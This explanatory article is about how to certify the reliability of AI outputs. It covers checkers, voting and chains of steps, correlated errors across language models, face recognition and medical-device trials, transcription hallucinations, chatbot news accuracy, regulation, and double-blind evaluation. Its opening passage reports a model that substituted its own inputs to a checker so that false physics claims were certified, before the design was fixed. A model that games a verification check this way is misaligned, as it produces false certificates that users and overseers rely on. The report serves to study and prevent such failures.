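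They also made impossible requests. In one, they asked the model to verify that two orbiting bodies with fixed masses of 36 and 29 suns had a "chirp mass", a quantity calculated from the two masses, of 50 suns. The correct value is 28.1. In one version of the system, the model itself passed the masses to the checker. It sometimes substituted a pair whose chirp mass was 50, and the checker correctly confirmed the calculation for that pair. On three such requests, repeated five times each, the system issued a false certificate in 10 of 15 trials.

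Vyas and Stoev fixed this by having the checker take the masses from the request and calculate the chirp mass itself. After the change, 80 trials under various conditions produced no false certificates. At 95% confidence, that result would rule out only false-certificate rates above about 3.7%. The design is a better reason to trust the certificates, because the model can no longer enter or change the values being certified.

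A mug order needs the same precaution, because checking that 12 − 9 = 3 offers little protection if the model proposing the order also supplies the 9. Even with this precaution, the physics certificates guarantee only that a design satisfies the checker's equations, which may leave out forces that matter in a laboratory.

### Which elementary outputs have a cheap check

Cheap checks exist where a rule or a record determines the right answer.

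| Output | Cheap check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A sum, product or division | Recalculate it or reverse the operation | The numbers or the choice of operation |
| The number of Ds in a typed word | Count them with an ordinary program | The typed word itself |
| A country's capital | Look it up in a reference table | The table |
| A cited article | Search a catalogue for it | Whether it supports the claim |
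| A quotation | Search the source for the exact words | The context |
| The number of mugs in a photograph | None | The count |
| The words on a worn sign | None | The reading |

Several errors described earlier belong in the upper rows. Multiplying 738 buses by 6 gives 4,428, not 4,422, and a one-line program finds the single D in "DEEPSEEK". With such checks, developers can keep these errors from reaching a later step without making the model more reliable.

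Most perception belongs in the lower rows, because checking a reading means doing it again. The exceptions are objects designed for checking. The last digit of a product barcode is calculated from the others, so misreading any single digit produces a mismatch. Mugs have no such digit, and although the shop could check its count against the weight on a scale under the shelf, that is a second measurement with errors of its own.

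## Chains and votes built from fallible outputs

Mug counts are hard to check, so a system that builds on them must tolerate some errors. If a conclusion needs n outputs to be correct, and each is correct with probability p independently of the others, the probability that all are correct is pⁿ. A thousand outputs that are each 99.9% likely to be correct will all be correct only 37% of the time. Raising that to 99% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 per output. For a million outputs, it requires about one in 100 million.

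Real chains can be more reliable, because some errors don't change the result. For example, a shop that keeps twelve mugs in stock orders none whether it counts 13 or 14. They can also be less reliable, because one error can cause others, as when today's wrong count is used in tomorrow's forecast.

### Adding up errors

A chain fails only if at least one of its outputs is wrong, so its failure rate is at most the sum of the outputs' error rates, whether or not the errors are independent.

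Leslie Valiant's *Robust Logics* (2000) develops a theory of reasoning with bounds of this kind. Valiant allowed small error rates both in learned yes-or-no judgments and in the learned rules that connect them, whereas Rivest and Sloan had required learned concepts never to err. He showed that the error of the conclusions stays bounded too. For example, if in 1% of photographs a classifier is wrong about whether a shelf is nearly empty, and in 2% the rule "nearly empty shelves need a delivery" fails, the conclusion is wrong in at most 3%.

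This holds only for photographs from the distribution used in learning, and the 3% is a share of all photographs. If only 4% of photographs show nearly empty shelves, the cases that matter most to the shop, the errors could affect three-quarters of them.

The sum of the error rates also grows quickly. For a thousand outputs, each with an error rate of 0.1%, it reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A long chain needs much more reliable parts, or a way to correct their errors.

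### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann studied such corrections in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He showed that a machine can be as reliable as we like even if its parts sometimes fail, provided that they fail rarely enough and independently. The basic method is to run three copies of a part and take a majority vote. If each copy errs with probability e, the vote is wrong with probability

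3e²(1 − e) + e³

which is about 0.03% when e is 1%.

But the part that takes the vote can fail too. If it gives the wrong result once in 1,000 votes, the final error rate can't fall below 0.1%, however good the three copies are. Von Neumann's design therefore carries each signal on a large bundle of wires instead of a single one. It treats the signal as "yes" if nearly all the wires carry "yes", and repeatedly takes votes among randomly chosen wires to correct those with the wrong value. Three-way votes can do this only if the voting parts fail less than one time in six. Above that rate, repeated voting gradually erases the signal, until each wire is about equally likely to carry "yes" or "no".

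Voting among language models avoids this particular difficulty, because an ordinary program can count the votes with practically no errors.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models that had to write out the whole solution almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

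Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, for each vote on a single move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy that determines every move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which went into the prompt for the next move, so no call had to process the hundreds of thousands of moves before it.

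The system discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked the model again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model tried to move disk 2 although disk 1 was on top of it. It then found three legal moves, although according to the instructions there should have been only one, and repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

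For each move, the system collected votes until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If there are only two candidates and each vote is right with probability p, the right one wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Reversing every vote makes the wrong answer win. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its reversal. At 99% accuracy and k = 3, this factor is 99³, or 970,299, so the vote picks the wrong answer about once in 970,300 moves.

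| Lead required (k) | Wrong decisions, at 99% accuracy | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | 4.1 |

One more vote per move raises the chance of a perfect solution from 34% to 98.9%. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on single moves that k = 3 should give at least a 95% chance of a perfect solution. With k = 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

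By the Clopper-Pearson formula, a single successful run shows only that the chance of success is at least 5%, at 95% confidence. The votes are better evidence, because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round, as the theory predicts.

The task was also unusually suitable because every move had exactly one right answer and the prompt contained everything needed to find it. An ordinary program could have solved the puzzle instantly. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a long plan, not whether they can invent one.

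Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and one peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and so moved disk 13 onto that peg. The two answers wrote the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as separate candidates. If they had matched, their votes would have added up against the right move.

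That case matters because p in the formula is the accuracy on one particular move, not the average over all moves. A model that averages 99% could make the same mistakes every time, like the steady counter in the first section. About 10,000 of the million moves would then go wrong whatever the value of k. Even one such move would have ruined the solution, and extra votes would only have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

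### Errors that voters share

If three mug counters each have a 1% error rate and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If 0.2% of photographs show a mug hidden behind a milk jug, which all three counters miss, and the rest of their errors are independent, the vote is wrong about 0.22% of the time, seven times as often. Adding more such counters brings the error rate closer to 0.2% but never below it.

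Engineers had already tried to avoid shared errors by having separate teams write the same program. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million tests on 27 versions that students at two universities had written independently from one specification. Most versions failed fewer than 1,000 of the tests, but separate programmers had trouble with the same difficult cases. Two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent, and eight failed together in two tests.

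Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

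Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error, and accurate models would do this most often. Wrong keys are unlikely to explain rates as high as 60%, but they could exaggerate how much agreement rises with accuracy.

A large panel of models can therefore be worth only a few independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula that the section on sampling used for repeated attempts, nine such votes carry as much information as

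9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely more than its best member at 71.8%, while a simulation with independent votes predicted about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. However, the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, so models might do better as a panel on questions with definite answers.

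Repeated votes by one model have the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed models' answers to graduate-level science questions, with each question asked 50 times per model. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was slightly more accurate overall. The result shows that a large majority can be almost worthless as evidence, although the 48% is a poor guide to error rates in elementary outputs, because these questions are much harder than reading a peg or a sign.

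### What correlations between pairs leave out

It might seem enough to measure how often each pair of models fails together. A small example shows why it isn't. Three counters look at four photographs, and each counter is wrong on two of them:

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: wrong counters | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | none | wrong on 3 of 4 |
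| Case B: wrong counters | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | wrong on 1 of 4 |

In both cases, every pair of counters fails together on exactly one photograph. The error rates and correlations are the same, but the vote is wrong three times as often in case A.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proposes measuring directly how often all the models are wrong, because a vote cannot choose a right answer that no model gave. All 67 models in one pool failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. That is more than twice the rate a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations between models. In a pool of 18 models, all failed the same five of 63 programming problems.

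On multiple-choice science questions, Chen found no question that every model failed. With dozens of models and four options, at least one model usually picks the right letter by luck, but this doesn't help a majority vote find it. When the models had to answer 79 of these questions without seeing the options, every model failed ten of them. This result is more relevant to mug counts and sign readings, which don't come with options either. It is also less certain, because AI judges marked the answers and some questions may be ambiguous without their options.

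Combining votes from different models can help if the models are about equally good. In one of Chen's comparisons, votes among different models of similar accuracy scored an average of 2.7 percentage points higher than repeated votes from the best model. When Chen combined models without regard to accuracy, the weaker ones often outvoted the best, and on a hard test the vote averaged ten points below the best model in each trio.

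Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much diversity is worth when two models check the same claims. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In one experiment, Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but these pairs still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. When the researchers read the verdicts another way, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. They conclude that accuracy matters more than diversity.

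That conclusion depends on the high error rates in their experiments. At an error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.36, the first term is only 0.01% and the second is 0.36%. Almost all the joint errors then come from the correlation, and lowering it to 0.26 would remove about a quarter of them. When outputs are reliable enough to build on, finding models that fail differently is therefore probably more valuable than the experiments suggest.

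Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without an answer key, that models share some errors. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. But the test misses a shared error if both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are then consistent.

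### Certifying a chain without assuming independence

Shared errors make votes less reliable but can make chains more reliable. The table shows this for two steps that are each right 90% of the time.

| When the two steps err | Both right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the same inputs | 90% | 90% |
| Independently | 81% | 99% |
| Never on the same inputs | 80% | 100% |

A two-step chain is right only when both steps are right, so it is most reliable when their errors coincide. With a backup, one right answer is enough if there is some way to recognise it, but the backup adds nothing if the errors always coincide.

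*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured both effects with pairs of AI agents on shop and finance tasks, such as adding up an order or applying a refund policy. Ordinary code marked the results. In 6,000 tasks, one copy of a model handed its work to another copy of the same model. The copies failed on 39% and 37% of tasks. Both succeeded on 60% of tasks and both failed on 36%. If the failures had been independent, those figures would have been 38% and 15%. In 90% of the tasks where at least one copy failed, both did.

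Some of these joint failures may have happened because the first copy passed bad work to the second, but copies that worked separately also tended to fail together. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the association. Whether the replacement came from the same company made no consistent difference.

A chain's certificate therefore shouldn't rest on independence. Knowing only the success rates p₁ to p_m of its m steps, we can guarantee that the whole chain succeeds with probability at least

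p₁ + p₂ + … + p_m − (m − 1)

or zero if this is negative. This is the sum of error rates again, written in terms of successes. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that it guarantees nothing whenever the average success rate is 1 − 1/m or less. That means 75% for four steps, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. The thousand-step chain at the start of this section is exactly at the limit, so its true success rate could be anything from 0% to 99.9%.

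They propose three tiers of certificate, depending on the evidence. Tier 0 is for chains that testers have run in full, and applies the Clopper-Pearson formula to the chain's successes and failures. Tier 1 is for chains that testers have run only in parts. It calculates the lowest success rate for the whole chain that is consistent with the measured success rates of single steps and small groups of steps, allowing for sampling error. Tier 2 fills the gaps with a statistical model of how failures are related.

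Tier 2 can be badly wrong, so Bhardwaj and colleagues report it only as a diagnostic. They simulated three steps whose individual and pairwise success rates fitted a standard model perfectly. The model estimated a 39% chance that all three would succeed, but the true chance was 33%. A lower bound meant to hold 95% of the time held in 72 of 200 trials with 250 tasks each, but in only two of 200 trials with 2,000 tasks each, because more data made the bound more precise around the wrong value.

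Tier 1 avoids this, but its guarantees are conservative. In 717 tasks, four copies of one model all succeeded 53% of the time. Using results for single copies and pairs, Tier 1 could guarantee only 25%, and adding results for groups of three raised this to 41%. But the testers had run all four copies on the same tasks, and applying the Clopper-Pearson formula to the 382 joint successes gives a guarantee of about 50%. Tier 1 is therefore mainly useful when nobody can run the full chain.

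Testing the full chain also requires less marking than testing each step. To guarantee 99% success for a thousand-step chain by adding up error rates, a tester must show that each step fails at most once in 100,000 runs. That means marking about 300,000 independently drawn steps and finding no errors. Running the whole chain 300 times involves the same number of steps, but the tester marks only the 300 final answers, and harmless mistakes in intermediate steps don't count as failures. The resulting certificate covers only that chain, with the same models and mix of tasks, while a certificate for a single step can support any chain that uses the step on similar inputs.

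## Records from deployed systems and official approval

A test of a chain or a single step covers the mix of tasks that the testers chose. Few organisations publish enough data to calculate a deployed system's error rate. Face recognition is the best-documented exception among perceptual outputs, because NIST has tested it for years on photographs that government agencies took in the course of their work.

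### Face recognition

A face recognition system compares two photographs, computes a similarity score and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. It makes a false match when it matches photographs of different people, and a false non-match when it fails to match photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common, so either rate means little without the other.

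A passport gate compares a traveller with one photograph, while a police search may compare a suspect with millions. Suppose that any two strangers have a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. An impostor who makes no effort to look like the passport's owner would almost never get through the gate. But a search for someone who isn't in a database of 1.6 million people has an 80% chance of at least one false match, if the comparisons are independent. To limit false alarms to one search in 1,000, the false-match rate per comparison would have to be about one in 1.6 billion.

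Face recognition software now misses few matches when the photographs are good. In NIST's 2018 test of searches through police mugshots, the best software failed to find the right person about 0.2% of the time, compared with 4% in 2014. NIST's Patrick Grother describes "broad durable gains" since then, based on the American developer Rank One's results from 2017 to 2026. He also warns about the risk of keeping an old algorithm in service. The rankings still change. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an algorithm Rank One submitted in 2026 had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate on pairs of mugshots and the fifth-lowest on pairs of border photographs.

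Face recognition is less accurate on poor photographs. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, noted in 2020 that one leading algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1% on good mugshots to 9.3% on pictures of people who were in shadow or not facing the camera. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives two causes of misses that affect some people more than others: weak lighting underexposes dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. An airport can correct both the lighting and the camera angle.

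False matches differ far more between groups, and better photographs don't remove the difference. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from US government databases. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests the training photographs matter.

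NIST later summarised these differences by dividing the worst group's error rate by an average over all groups, so a ratio of 1 means that all groups have the same error rate. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that in the 2022 results this ratio was almost always between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but ranged from about 6 to over 300 for false matches.

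In a 2022 example, Grother set one algorithm's threshold so that searches of a database of 1.6 million people gave a false alarm once in 1,000 searches for men aged 30 to 45. At the same threshold, the rate for another group defined by age and sex was one in 35. A certificate for "one false alarm in 1,000 searches" would be accurate for the first group but would understate the second group's rate by a factor of almost 30.

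Even these tests don't give the error rate of a police investigation. Many police searches use no threshold and return the most similar faces, so they suggest someone even when the culprit isn't in the database. Officers then decide what to do with the list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a mistaken face match. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. The software made the first mistake, but anyone who compared Woodruff with the footage could have caught it.

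Nine is a minimum, since some wrongful arrests never become public. We also can't calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many searches the police made.

### The trial of an eye-disease detector

Medicine has better records, because a developer has to run a trial before selling a diagnostic device. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. A nurse or assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist, with no doctor reading the photographs first.

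Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues published the trial that year. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no known history of diabetic retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Specialists at an independent reading centre made the reference diagnoses using wider photographs and retinal scans that the software never received, which made for a considerably better standard than a second reading of the same images. Of the 852 patients with a reference diagnosis, the software gave a result for 819 (96.1%).

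| | More than mild disease | Mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| Software said "refer" | 173 | 65 |
| Software said "don't refer" | 25 | 556 |

The software correctly identified 87.4% of the patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and 89.5% of those without it (its specificity). The measured sensitivity was above the 85% target, but the published 95% interval started at 81.8%, so the trial did not rule out a true sensitivity below the target.

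Of the patients the software referred, 73% had the disease. That share depends on how common the disease is, which was 24% among these 819 patients. If only 2.4% had it, 17% of referrals would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

In 2018, Amber van der Heijden and colleagues reported a similar result for an earlier version of the software, used on 1,415 people in routine Dutch diabetes care. Only 898 of them, or 63%, had photographs that both the experts and the software considered good enough. By one medical scale, 2.4% of these 898 people needed a referral. The software found 91% of them, but only 12% of its referrals were correct. By a second scale, 8.1% needed a referral, and the software found only 68% of them. The software's outputs were the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the choice of scale. The experts also often disagreed with one another.

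Other systems for the same task have varied widely in sensitivity. In 2021, Aaron Lee and colleagues ran seven algorithms on photographs of 23,724 US veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. They did not reveal which algorithm was which, so a clinic could not use the results to choose one.

Researchers have since also studied whether a fallible detector does any good, apart from how often it errs. Risa Wolf and colleagues reported a randomised trial in 2024 with 164 people aged 8 to 21. Everyone offered an autonomous AI exam on the spot at the clinic had their eyes examined within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. A test that misses one case in eight finds more disease than a better test that most patients skip. But the FDA had authorised IDx-DR only for people aged 22 and over, and the 2018 trial provides little evidence about its error rate in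 children.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

Hospitals use general-purpose systems that have not been through a trial of this kind. Many companies have built transcription products with Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues published *Careless Whisper*, a study of passages in Whisper's transcripts that nobody had spoken. In one recording, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript added a knife and several killings.

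Koenecke and colleagues had Whisper transcribe 13,140 short recordings twice, some weeks apart in spring 2023. They looked for words that appeared in only one of the two transcripts, checked those cases by ear, and found invented passages in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses, and 1.2% for other speakers. About 38% of the invented passages were harmful in some way, such as by describing violence. The method misses any invented passage that Whisper repeats word for word in both transcripts, so the true rate may be higher.

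By December 2023, only 12 of those 187 recordings still led Whisper to invent text. Updates to Whisper may explain part of the drop. But Koenecke and colleagues had picked these recordings because one of two attempts went wrong, and a system whose errors vary between attempts will often get such a recording right the next time, even without an update. Transcribing all 13,140 recordings again would have been a fairer test of the updates.

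A 1% rate per recording adds up over a long conversation. If a ten-minute visit to a doctor consists of 60 such segments, each with an independent 1% chance of an invention, 45% of visits would have at least one. This may partly explain why other reported figures are much higher. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that one developer had found inventions in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. Such reports omit how the transcripts were chosen and what counted as an invention, so they are much weaker evidence than Koenecke's study.

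The same article described a Whisper-based medical transcription tool from the company Nabla that some 30,000 clinicians used. Nabla deleted the original audio for privacy reasons, so nobody can check a doubtful sentence against what the patient said or measure the error rate afterwards.

The 2025 paper *Calm-Whisper* traced part of the cause to a few attention heads, small components that select which information to use. On recordings of noise without speech, three of the 20 heads in one version of the system accounted for over 75% of the inventions. Retraining those three on noise reduced the inventions by more than 80% and barely affected accuracy on ordinary speech.

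### Chatbots and the news

Studies of chatbots and news have produced some of the most alarming percentages, but most of those percentages don't measure factual errors. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* describes a December 2024 study in which 45 BBC journalists judged four assistants' answers to 100 questions about the news. The journalists scored impartiality, context, sourcing and the separation of fact from opinion as well as accuracy, and found significant problems in 51% of the answers.

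The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC repeated the exercise in 2025 with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, whose journalists rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) misstates the 45% figure in its title, because that figure includes sourcing problems as well as errors.

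Two American studies from 2026 show a similar gap between a broad measure and a narrow one. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. The other study tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on practical questions about voting. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on it.

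| Study | Broad measure | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC, news | 45% with any significant problem | 20% with a major problem of accuracy |
| Forum AI, elections | 90% failing on accuracy, bias or sources | Nearly 36% with a factual error |
| Voting study, October 2026 | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate | 5.9% that could mislead a voter |

For someone who needs a polling date, the last of the six figures is the most useful, but it averages products with very different error rates. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

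Performance can also depend on the language of the question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots on current BBC stories, found that they performed worse in Hindi. The chatbots relied heavily on English-language sources even for news from elsewhere, and those sources sometimes gave different figures.

All these studies rely on raters, whose judgments of "missing context" can't be checked against an answer key the way a count of mugs can. Publishers also have a commercial interest in how AI companies use their journalism. Their factual corrections may still be right, but this interest is a reason to give more weight to the narrow measures, which other people can check.

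### Full Fact's daily questions

A one-time survey can't show whether a system's answers change from day to day. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility.

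Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the sensitive questions. Errors often occurred where a rule had changed, or where a chatbot gave one answer for the whole UK although the rule differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a few cases a chatbot contradicted its earlier answers, and one stopped answering coherently. A user who asks only once cannot notice these problems.

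Asking the same 22 questions every day for 70 days gives 1,540 answers per chatbot. That is plenty for studying how answers drift, but for estimating an overall error rate, the effective sample size is still close to 22. If the questions were a random sample of what people ask and a chatbot got everything right, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of questions it gets wrong would still be 12.7%. Full Fact chose the questions for their public importance, so they aren't a random sample.

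In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini about claims that its reporters were about to debunk. In five months it recorded 39 major errors. Several models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real, and four of the five misdated a video of a London march by eight months. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Its reporters also chose claims that had already fooled people, so these cases were much harder than average.

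OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer connection rather than the ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the model links to posts instead of the images themselves. Google called the Gemini models out of date and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when staff retested them. Google's first objection is fair for Gemini 2.5, but less so for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also made errors. The retest is weak evidence because Google ran it after Full Fact contacted the company, and the published fact checks may have been available to the model by then.

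Full Fact observed this effect. After its articles appeared, some models gave corrected answers and cited those articles as the reason. Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its new answer included the false claim that he was not the mayor. A correct answer on the second attempt therefore shows only that the model can find a published correction, not that it can detect a new fake.

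### What the rules require

An official approval could in principle state a maximum error rate, as Levy and Perl propose, but the main current rules for learned systems mostly require something else.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", perform consistently throughout their life, and resist errors and attacks. The instructions for use must state the accuracy level and how the provider measured it. The article sets no minimum accuracy. A provider that declared an accuracy of 88% would meet the duty to declare a figure, but would still have to argue that 88% is appropriate for the system's purpose.

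The law also doesn't treat many elementary outputs, such as a count of mugs, as high-risk. It does treat software that picks people out of a crowd by their faces as high-risk, but not software that only confirms a traveller's identity. For systems that identify people at a distance, Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

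These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In June, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them so that the necessary standards would be ready (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The Council of the EU has since given its final approval. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that EU safety law already regulates (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Until those dates, nobody can rely on Article 15 for a declared accuracy figure.

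Aviation's numerical targets, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, apply to aircraft functions and not to a neural network by itself. In 2024 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance on how developers should build the case for a learned component. They define the conditions in which it will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, keep separate data for the final test, and provide a numerical bound on how much worse the component may perform on new inputs than in testing. EASA leaves the size of that bound to the developer's safety analysis. For large networks, theoretical bounds are often too loose to be useful, so developers have to rely mostly on a test with fresh data.

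The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have developed a companion document, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324 and titled as a process standard. It describes the steps and records a developer needs, mainly for systems that stop learning before they go into service.

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a category for retinal diagnostic software. Makers in this category must measure sensitivity and specificity in clinical tests and report the results on the label, but the rule sets no minimum for either. The IDx-DR authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it specifies the camera. Of the approvals described here, this comes closest to certifying a class of outputs, because the class, the measured error rates and the conditions are all public.

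Retraining would normally make such evidence obsolete. Since 2022, US law has let a device maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release the listed updates without applying again. This is sensible, but it gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%.

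| Rule or guidance | Maximum error rate | Declared figure | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None, only an "appropriate" level | Yes, in the instructions for use | Mostly in neighbouring articles |
| EASA guidance | None for the network itself | Yes, including a bound for new inputs | Yes |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard | None | Results against the developer's own requirements | Yes |
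| FDA rule for retinal software | None | Yes, on the label | Yes, including for planned updates |

A high ranking in a government test is not an approval. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) states that naming a product does not imply recommendation or endorsement, although vendors often advertise their rankings.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

If independent testers of a commercial model send their questions to the company, the questions may end up in training data and make later scores too high. The company could send its weights to the testers instead, but it would risk losing its most valuable property. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of what it calls double-blind evaluation, which avoids both risks.

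*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes running the test inside a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the building can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. One side sends in the model's weights and the other sends in the questions, each only after checking that the fingerprint matches the one it expects. The program runs once both sides have approved it, and the results go to whichever side they agreed on beforehand.

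In one test, the nonprofit AVERI evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from the industry group MLCommons that no model had ever processed. In another, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions. Both tests were about harmful responses, not elementary outputs, and Trask and colleagues report no scores. The pilot tested the method. An earlier trial in 2024, between Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, used only public material. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that trial fell short of the main goal because neither side had anything to lose.

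The protection assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together against the user. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the service that verified the chip's signature, so the testers had to trust the company they were testing more than the design intends. Trask and colleagues acknowledge Google's role in the verification. They also acknowledge that AVERI accepted the arrangement even though some of the code that ran the model was proprietary and AVERI could not inspect all of it.

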